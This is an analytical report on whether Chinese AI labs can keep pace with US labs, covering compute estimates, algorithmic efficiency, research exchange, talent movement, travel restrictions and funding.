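Kimi K3 is a good test of how far these savings go, because it came close to the US frontier on general tasks in July 2026. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat 2.0 and applies the same formula:

6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations (FLOP)

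Cunningham reports 2.4 × 10^25, about 10% more than these inputs give. That discrepancy matters much less than the guess about the amount of text, because doubling the number of tokens would double the answer. The formula also leaves out attention, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

By either figure, K3's pretraining used a little over twice as much compute as LongCat's. That was less than a quarter of the 10^26-operation threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. A lab can evidently build a strong model with less compute than US officials once associated with the frontier.

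This does not show that Moonshot is more efficient than its US rivals, which do not publish their training compute and also look for ways to use less compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, which it denies, K3 also relied on computation done on Anthropic's chips.

The same formula gives a rough check on Liang's chip numbers. A model with 800 billion active parameters, trained on as much text as K3, would need about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times K3's total. Scaling up Cunningham's training times gives five or six weeks on 50,000 GB300s and about three months on 200,000 Ascend 950DTs. Both are realistic lengths for a training run, so Liang's numbers are plausible.

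### Does it take many chips to invent better methods?

Labs also need compute to discover savings like these, and a shortage could slow that down. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, went back to the original papers, and added up the compute used in each paper's experiments. These are some of the results, with an H100 counted as 1,000 trillion operations a second:

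| Method | What it does | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training data structures among chips | negligible | 50 |

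The experiments behind the transformer used about 1/500,000 of the compute estimated for K3. A quarter of the 36 methods needed almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics faster and can be tested in a short run. Some of them still need many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed with no more than eight H100s and no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The answer was about half. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips are about 2,500 times the eight-chip limit. Barnett concludes that US chip controls are "unlikely to slow rates of AI algorithmic progress" in rival countries. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours limits on AI development and would presumably have preferred to find that compute limits work well.

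The study is good evidence that Chinese labs can still make discoveries, but much weaker evidence about how fast they make them. Barnett counted only experiments that appeared in the papers, and points out that failed ones may have used a lot more compute. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The compute behind a typical discovery is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed more than negligible computation. Barnett projects that the median will be 10^24 operations by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, one such experiment would take about a month. A lab that can spare 5,000 of its 20,000 chips could run about 60 a year, and a lab with 20 times as many chips could run 1,200. Both could test any single idea, but the larger lab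 could run far more experiments that fail.

Scarcity could partly make up for this by changing how researchers work. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They may also look for different kinds of improvements that take little compute to find.

### How much can efficiency make up for?

Better methods let a Chinese lab improve, but they bring it closer to the US frontier only if US labs do not use them too. DeepSeek publishes its methods and models, so if it finds a way to halve the cost of training, OpenAI can adopt it, and a US lab with 20 times the compute would keep that advantage. Some methods are of little use to US labs. Meituan, for example, says that arranging its chips into groups of up to 48 machines raised training speed by about 30 per cent. But such methods mostly compensate for weaker hardware and do not put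 the Chinese lab ahead.

Large clusters also help labs find and use some improvements. Suppose a new design saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small model and two-thirds in a very large one. A lab that can only test small models may discard it, and a lab that can only train medium-sized ones gets only part of the benefit. Barnett acknowledges that confirming a method at full scale may take far more compute than the original paper used. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek could force its way through training a much bigger model, but could not do enough research beforehand to do it well.

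When a lab announces a cheap training run, it is easy to overlook the computing used for that research. If K3's final run used at most a fifth of the total, as Cunningham suggests, the whole programme needed at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations. On 20,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the final run would take about a month and the whole programme more than five months, with no chips left to serve customers. DeepSeek could therefore build a model like K3, but it would have little computing capacity for a second attempt.

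A rough calculation shows what a shortage on this scale might cost in time. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, and the compute in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. Together these multiply a leading lab's effective compute by 12.6 each year. A lab that uses the same methods with a twentieth of the compute would be behind by

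ln 20 / ln 12.6 ≈ 1.2 years

or about 14 months, which is within Liang's range of 12 to 18. CAISI measured a lag of only eight months for DeepSeek V4. If both figures are right, DeepSeek lost about 14 months to its shortage of compute and won back six by other means. More efficient methods may account for some of the six, but so may distillation, or the large share of US compute that goes to serving customers instead of training. The export controls themselves cost DeepSeek less than the full 14 months, because even without them it could not have paid for as many chips as OpenAI.

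## Do Chinese labs still need research published in the United States?

Chinese labs have learned a great deal from American research, and only part of it came from papers. They can copy a method if a paper explains it well enough, and they can learn from a product that something is possible even if its maker keeps the method secret. They also rely on software that US companies wrote. If exchange between the two countries ended, Chinese labs would lose access to some of these sources more easily than others.

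### A paper, a product and a set of tools

The most important published method is the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. Earlier designs read a text one word after another, which made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer processes a whole training text together and uses attention to relate the words, so labs could train on far more text. The paper gave enough detail for any competent team to rebuild it. China's national AI plan came out shortly afterwards, and Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that its drafters could not have known what the paper would lead to. Google cannot withdraw the method, and Chinese labs can use it without further help from the company.

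OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave other labs good evidence that reinforcement learning was worth a lot of compute. OpenAI reported that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but hid its full reasoning and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper on how to get similar results. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had published in February 2024. Outsiders don't know how much o1 influenced DeepSeek, which may already have been working on large-scale reinforcement learning.

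Knowing what works helps a lab most when it is short of chips. Suppose one of ten promising ideas works, and a Chinese lab needs a month to test each. Finding the right one by testing them in random order would take 5.5 months on average. A US lab with 20 times the compute might need about eight days. If the Chinese lab can then tell from the US lab's product which idea works, it can test that one first and save an average of 4.5 months. A real product gives only a hint of the method, so the saving would usually be smaller.

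The main software tools are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Nvidia's CUDA. PyTorch lets a researcher describe a model in a few lines of code, then works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch uses CUDA to run the calculations. PyTorch is open source, so Chinese labs could keep using and improving the copies they have. CUDA belongs to Nvidia, but a lab that switched to Huawei's chips would not need it.

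China also has alternatives to PyTorch, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. But Huawei maintains an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on its Ascend chips, presumably because customers don't want to rewrite their code. Without new versions of PyTorch, Chinese labs would need more engineering time, but they could still train models.

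### US labs publish less and Chinese labs publish more

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs built their first models on Meta's open-weight Llama after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They soon stopped needing it, and Meta has since become less open. Luong reports that Meta withheld the largest Llama 4 model in 2025 and planned to keep its next generation closed, partly because it worried that Chinese labs were learning from Llama. Other leading US labs treat their training methods and data as trade secrets.

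Chinese labs, by contrast, have increasingly released open models. Epoch AI's database listed 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the US total rose from 213 to 622. The United States still had more open models, but it had even more closed ones. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a state media report.

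Chinese labs also limit what they share. They publish model weights and technical reports but rarely their training data. Nvidia, by contrast, released its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in June 2026 with the training recipe and much of the training data.

### Techniques from Chinese labs

DeepSeek developed a version of mixture of experts with many small experts, its own form of sparse attention, and GRPO. GRPO has clearly spread to the United States. It modifies PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward an answer will get. The main model learns from the difference between the actual reward and the prediction.

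The critic is often as large as the model being trained. For R1, that would have meant another 671 billion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would take 17 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and training them would take several times as much memory. GRPO doesn't need a critic because it uses the group's average reward instead of the critic's prediction, but the model has to write a whole group of answers to each question.

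Nvidia used GRPO to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 16 attempts at each problem, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Its engineers also modified DeepSeek's small-expert design, and when training became unstable they used a DeepSeek measure of how unevenly the experts were sharing the work. Methods also pass between US and Chinese labs in both directions. In 2024, researchers at Meta published a way to train a model to predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek used it in V3 later that year, and Nvidia now uses it too.

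Nvidia trained Nemotron on the outputs of Chinese models as well. DeepSeek V3.2 generated about 370,000 conversations in which a model works at a command line, and DeepSeek models generated solutions to millions of mathematics problems. Models from Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba supplied examples of chat, web search and software repair. Nvidia also used DeepSeek's R1 to help write examples of CUDA code. This supports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement that US companies distil Chinese models too, although Nvidia did it openly with models that anyone can download.

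Sparse attention has spread mainly within China. According to Ding's *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek introduced its version in September 2025, and Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since adopted it or something similar. Ding suspects that adopting sparse attention was a mistake, and writes that it may be part of the reason open models went from about three months behind closed ones in October 2025 to about six months behind by late 2026.

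Ding's argument is based on a task in which a model must combine clues from all over a text to work out where the answer is, then retrieve it. A programmer does something similar when tracing a bug through many files. A model with full attention can do the task in two layers, but Ding proves that a sparse model with a fixed number of layers does barely better than guessing if it selects too few tokens at each layer.

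That limit is unlikely to explain the gap. Ding also proves that a sparse model can solve the task perfectly if

k^(L − 1) > N

where k is the number of tokens it selects, L is the number of layers and N is roughly the length of the text. With k = 2,048, three layers are enough for a million tokens, because 2,048² is about 4.2 million. Large models have dozens of layers. A harder task might still use them up, but Ding has not shown that this happens in practice, and closed US labs don't reveal whether they use sparse attention themselves. Still, if sparse attention does turn out to be a mistake, nearly all the leading Chinese labs have made it together.

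### US products built on Chinese models

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, after users spotted references to Kimi. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). To train an equivalent starting model itself, Cursor would have needed a third more compute than it used and people who know how to pretrain a large model.

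Chen (2026) reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service chatbots. Other companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, use Chinese models to save money, according to Chan and O'Brien (2026) in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*.

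It is hard to say how commonly US companies build on Chinese models. Luong cites a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80 per cent of US start-ups do, but the estimate apparently covered only start-ups that use open models, so the share of all start-ups would be much lower. Companies may also prefer not to mention that they use Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at US companies refer to these models in their papers, but US patents almost never do.

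### Why paper counts say little about frontier models

China publishes more AI papers than any other country. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index. The index lists 50 top models from the US in 2025 and 30 from China.

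These figures leave out discoveries that labs keep secret. Suppose US labs make 60 important discoveries in a year and Chinese labs make 40. If the US labs keep 20 of theirs secret, China's share of the published discoveries rises from 40 to 50 per cent, even though its labs have made no more discoveries.

Most AI papers also have little to do with frontier models. They cover topics as varied as medical scans and traffic cameras, and a simple count treats a paper on a minor improvement the same as the one that introduced the transformer. Citations are a better guide to influence, but they favour labs that release their models, because researchers who use an open model usually cite the paper that describes it.

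### Do Chinese labs contribute as much as they take?

Luong argues that Chinese labs are now central to the innovations that drive frontier progress and that some of their advances have become industry standards. Two of Luong's examples, mixture of experts and step-by-step reasoning, are weak because DeepSeek popularised them but did not invent them. Nvidia's use of GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek did invent, is better evidence.

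The opposing view is that Chinese labs follow directions that US labs test first at great expense. ChatGPT and o1 both fit this pattern. US labs can also afford much larger experiments. By Luong's figures, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek's best-known techniques mostly lower the cost of doing things that labs already knew were possible.

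Secrecy makes it impossible to know how much each side takes from the other. OpenAI and Anthropic may use Chinese methods without saying so, or may have discovered the same methods earlier and not published them. Chinese labs probably now give the leading closed US labs at least as much in published methods as they get back. But they still depend on those US labs to show which expensive ideas are worth trying.

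### What would end with the exchange?

If US researchers stopped publishing, Chinese labs would lose new work from universities and from companies such as Google and Nvidia. They would lose less from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish little about their best models. They would still see what new US products could do, because US companies have to sell them. Chinese labs would keep improving, but each would have to rediscover more for itself.

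Chinese labs might lose more if they stopped sharing with one another. When six labs test different ideas and publish the results, each learns from experiments run on all six labs' chips. Otherwise they would repeat one another's work, which is especially wasteful when chips are scarce. Even large companies build on rivals' models. ByteDance, for example, made a widely used video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's.

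Releasing weights also helps a lab that cannot serve all its customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Other companies can use the weights to run the model on their own chips. Moonshot earns less from those users, but Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese labs could start charging cloud companies to host their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

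Some Chinese labs have begun to set limits on releasing model weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into three levels in each area of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model in one of these areas needs approval from an internal ethics committee before DeepSeek releases its weights, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must also show a sufficient safety margin. The company says it remains committed to open weights. But because the policy compares each model with what is available, DeepSeek would have to review more of its models if its rivals stopped releasing theirs.

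MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of M4 and will offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). MiniMax said M4 could break some modern encryption schemes and find serious flaws in widely used software.

The Chinese government could stop releases altogether. Webster thinks it has allowed them so far because they bring Chinese companies attention and influence abroad. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already monitors the Chinese internet closely. It might change its mind if a model made cyberattacks on China much easier.

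US companies could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind. Their best alternative might be Nemotron, which Nvidia says is about as accurate as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from April 2026. But to train Nemotron's successors, Nvidia would need another source of examples to replace new Chinese models.

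## Does China have the researchers it needs?

Published methods help a lab only if its staff can make them work. China trains enough researchers who can do this to staff many capable labs. Far fewer of them have worked on training runs as large as those at OpenAI or Google, and Chinese companies have hired people from both, presumably partly for that experience.

### Who built DeepSeek's models?

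*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. It used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions authors list on their papers. A June 2026 Hoover update added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

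| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors named on the papers | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with US ties had those ties for only one year. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* says that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's model. That is an exaggeration if Hoover's records are even roughly right. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers in Hoover's update, only ten had purely Chinese careers. DeepSeek's core team therefore seems to have more foreign experience than the rest of its staff, though some of the other 21 may simply have no known institution.

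The records contain some obvious mistakes. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in Latin letters, and OpenAlex can merge their careers. The 2025 study places DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving between China and the United States several times, although he studied and built his businesses in Hangzhou. Such errors add foreign institutions to people's records, so the share who never left China may be higher than 55 per cent. But someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything would appear never to have left.

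DeepSeek may not be typical of Chinese labs either. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all given senior posts to people from US labs.

### Where top researchers study and work

The Paulson Institute, a US think tank, sampled researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. Most of the figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the 38 per cent figure comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

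| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| At a US institution | 59% | 42% |
| At a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |

Chinese graduates at US institutions made up about 16 per cent of all authors in both years (27 per cent of the 59 per cent at US institutions, then 38 per cent of 42 per cent). Chinese graduates as a whole grew from 29 per cent of authors to nearly half, so the fraction of them working in the United States fell from more than half to about a third. The United States still attracted many Chinese researchers, but nearly all the growth happened elsewhere, mostly in China.

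By 2025 Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation at NeurIPS, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA. Counts of papers like this one leave out the work that the leading US labs keep secret.

Stanford's popular count of AI authors and inventors is no use for this comparison because China must be missing from it. Stanford's AI Index counts 220,520 in the United States and puts India second with 50,460, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*, but China publishes too many AI papers to rank below India.

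### Dozens of labs and three leaders

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China's strength is the number of its labs. Gul counts three US companies competing at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached OpenRouter's top three in the month it was released.

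These cases are good evidence that China has plenty of skilled engineers, since even a food delivery company could find enough to train a very large model. They are weaker evidence that China has the researchers to build frontier models, because LongCat is not one and a model's use on a marketplace depends on price as well as quality.

Gul also says that with so many labs there is "no single point of failure". If ten labs each had an independent one-in-five chance of making a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

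1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Three labs with a 50 per cent chance each would do about as well, with an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But the Chinese labs' chances are not independent, because a chip shortage hurts all of them at once. Spreading researchers and chips across ten companies also makes each one less likely to succeed. Gul's argument works better for progress that a small team can make with few chips than for progress that needs one very large training run.

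### Most Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed

Nine in ten of the Chinese nationals who finished AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, checked whether researchers had kept staying as US-China relations got worse. They took the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from China and were at US institutions, and looked up where each worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

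With a sample of only 100, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent, and the count came before most of the changes of 2026. The count is still much better evidence on retention than Hoover's finding that 70 per cent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Hoover sampled only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, so most of them would be in China anyway. If 1,000 Chinese researchers went to the United States and 900 stayed, a study of Chinese labs' staff would find only people from the other 100. Hoover concludes that US institutions have a retention problem, but its data cannot establish that.

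But even when retention is high, the few people who leave can be important. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, is one of the ten who went to China. Two of the others took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Together, the figures imply a fall of only about 45 per cent before the last year. They cover people from every country, and more researchers still enter the United States than leave it (Fortune, 2026). The latest drop may also be overstated if the index relies on published papers, because recent arrivals may not have published since moving.

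Chinese academics in all subjects are leaving the US in growing numbers. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports thousands of departures and gives uncertain US funding and larger Chinese research budgets as two of the reasons.

### Why experience of large training runs is scarce

Some training problems appear only at very large scale. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 1,000 chips, one fails about every 44 hours, and engineers can restart the run by hand. In a cluster of 100,000, one fails about every 26 minutes, so software has to find the fault, bring in a spare and resume the run automatically. A large model can also become unstable in training even if smaller versions were stable. An engineer who has seen this before might find the cause in hours, while one who hasn't might waste weeks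 of computing time.

Few people get the chance to learn this, because even a rich lab does only a few such runs a year. Meituan's engineers gained some of this experience with LongCat, but they used weaker chips and far less compute than the largest US runs.

### Hiring from US labs

A Chinese company that cannot do such a run can hire someone who has done one. ByteDance made Wu Yonghui head of foundational research for its AI models in February 2025, according to TechNode (2025). Wu had been a vice president at Google DeepMind and worked on its Gemini models. Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026) listed Wu as based in San Jose, California, in June 2026, so a researcher can apparently join a Chinese company without moving to China.

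Yao Shunyu, who studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024, has since moved back to China. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he became Tencent's chief AI scientist and the head of its new language-model department in December 2025, at 28. "It feels great to be back in China," he said the next month, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026). Chinese media guessed that his pay was worth more than 100 million yuan ($14 million), but Tencent called that a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*.

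In March 2026 Alibaba hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind to lead post-training for its Qwen models, as KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* reports. Zhou replaced Yu Bowen. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, and several core team members had also just left, and a senior DeepMind employee publicly invited Qwen researchers to apply there, according to TechNode (2026).

Chinese companies also compete with one another for staff. *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up* (Osawa, Liu and Yang) describes Tencent hiring from ByteDance. ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options to keep people from leaving, and a Chinese robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor. Such pay suggests that China is short of experienced leaders, though not of capable engineers.

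### Visas and passports

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move. In May 2025 the US State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", though President Trump later said Chinese students were welcome. That September, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications to bring in workers on the H-1B visa, which US technology companies use widely. Sheehan and Zhuang trace these difficulties to 2018, when Chinese students began to face long delays in renewing their visas. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

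The Chinese government is trying to keep top AI talent from leaving the country. Early in 2026 it restricted travel by senior DeepSeek staff, then extended the controls to other private firms, whose top researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May, key people at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The government had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

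New rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop people who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving China (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. The government expects to add more names to the list of people who need permission (吳, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, 2026).

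These limits probably help Chinese labs keep their current researchers, at least for now, but they also make it harder to attract people from abroad. A researcher who leaves California for a senior job at DeepSeek might need permission to go back and visit friends, and so might the researcher's family. Bloomberg's report, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), suggests that ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them. According to Nusca, Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

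### Are people or chips the tighter limit?

Researchers are worth more to a lab with plenty of chips, because they can test more of their ideas. Chips are likewise worth more to a lab with good researchers. A simple formula shows how this works:

research output = √(researchers × compute)

Nobody knows the real relationship, but this version captures the diminishing returns from adding only researchers or only compute, since doubling just one of them raises output by 41 per cent. Suppose a US and a Chinese lab have equally good teams of the same size, and the US lab has 20 times the compute. The US lab's output is then about 4.5 times as high (the square root of 20), and the Chinese lab would need 20 times as many researchers to match it. One more researcher would also add 4.5 times as much output at the US lab as at the Chinese lab, so the US lab can afford to pay much more for the same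 person. One more chip, however, would add 4.5 times as much output at the Chinese lab as at the US lab.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, behaves as if the lab is shorter of chips than of researchers. ChinaTalk reports, from the leaked account of his meeting with investors, that assigned work takes up no more than half of DeepSeek researchers' time. They can spend the rest on their own projects, as long as compute is available. A lab badly short of researchers would be less likely to allow this, although Liang also thinks that free time produces better ideas.

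China probably has enough researchers for its labs to keep improving, and more graduates alone would do little to help them keep pace. A few more people who have led frontier training runs could help, mainly by preventing expensive mistakes, but they could not make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

AI agents that do research would make a large workforce less of an advantage, because agents run on chips. If agents did all the work in the formula and their number rose in proportion to compute, the US lab would have 20 times as many researchers along with 20 times the compute, and its output would be 20 times as high instead of 4.5 times. This is an extreme case, since people still choose which problems to work on and judge the results. China's many junior engineers would be the first to lose some of their value, because routine coding and testing are the easiest tasks for agents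 to take over.

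## Can Chinese labs' progress now sustain itself?

Chinese labs' progress would sustain itself if they could keep improving their models with only the chips, data, money, people and ideas available in China. Hardly anyone says they have reached this point, but several analysts come close to saying so. In testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that export controls had pushed Chinese labs and chipmakers to work together and create "a closed AI development loop that excludes U.S. technology". Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese labs in the near term but are unlikely to halt their progress in the long run. Cunningham concludes that China's AI hardware and software are "approaching practical self-sufficiency", though with a substantial loss of efficiency.

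These claims combine four cycles that can be checked separately. A lab's models can write training data for their successors. Revenue and investment can pay for the next model. Demand for computing can finance better Chinese chips. Models can also speed up research.

### Training data from a lab's own models

This cycle works in China. DeepSeek used its own models to make most of R1's post-training data. According to Luong, Zhipu trained separate models for reasoning, coding and agent work, then used them to teach a single general model.

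Post-training alone can still make a model much better, without another big pretraining run. At the end of July, DeepSeek released an update of V4 Flash with the same design and size as the April preview. Cunningham reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, after extra post-training it scored well above the preview of the larger V4 Pro on several agent and coding tests. The results don't show where the training data came from.

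Chinese chips can probably do this work too. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Huawei Ascends allotted to DeepSeek could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, while paying customers need 3 to 10 trillion. At the lowest capacity and highest demand in those ranges, 1 trillion tokens a day would be spare. That includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, but if only 1 per cent were new writing, DeepSeek would get 10 billion tokens a day, more than double the 4.3 billion in R1's whole set of examples. The demand estimate leaves out DeepSeek's free chat service, so the spare capacity may be much smaller.

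Luong expects Chinese factories and robots to become another source of data, one that US labs cannot easily copy. The Chinese government lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Chan describes how local governments have set up laboratories where human operators collect training data for robots. Such data should help models that control machines, but it is unlikely to help much with coding or scientific research.

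### Money for the next model

Investors have been willing to fund Chinese AI labs in 2026. Cunningham reports that Moonshot's latest round grew to $3.5 billion, valuing the company at $35 billion, and that the company was already discussing another round at a $50 billion valuation before a stock market listing. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, according to Luong. DeepSeek held its first institutional round in July, then paused the next one.

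At the September price, Moonshot's $3.5 billion would buy roughly 94,000 Ascend 950DTs, near the top of Cunningham's range for developing a model like Kimi K3. The round could pay for about one more model of that size, with little left over for salaries, electricity or serving customers. After that, Moonshot would have to earn much more or raise more money from investors.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to a Financial Times story cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. That two-month increase is larger than the combined revenue of seven leading Chinese developers, $10.7 billion. At July's rate, Anthropic takes in as much as Moonshot's whole funding round about every 20 days. The combined revenue of the leading US developers, excluding Google's Gemini, is also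 growing faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026.

AI developers' revenue does not cover the cost of data centres in either China or the US. Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is about 13 times the seven developers' revenue, and US data centre investment is about eight times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of roughly $100 billion. Both ratios are crude, because data centres have many other customers. But Anthropic expected to make a profit in the third quarter, at least by its own measure, while Chinese start-ups depend much more on investors' patience.

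Chinese labs also earn less from each user. They give away most of their models, and Luong says consumers in China are less willing to pay for software. Low prices won the labs customers abroad, but some US models are now cheaper. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs five times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Sol.

The state makes up part of the shortfall. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the government subsidises customers' use of Chinese models, according to Luong. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund that has robotics as a key target. The entire fund is about a fifth of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Public money on that scale can keep labs in business for years if investors lose interest, but it cannot match what US companies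 spend.

### Demand for Chinese chips

Export controls have strengthened this cycle by pushing Nvidia out of the market. Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those, according to figures Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the market. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025 and plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026.

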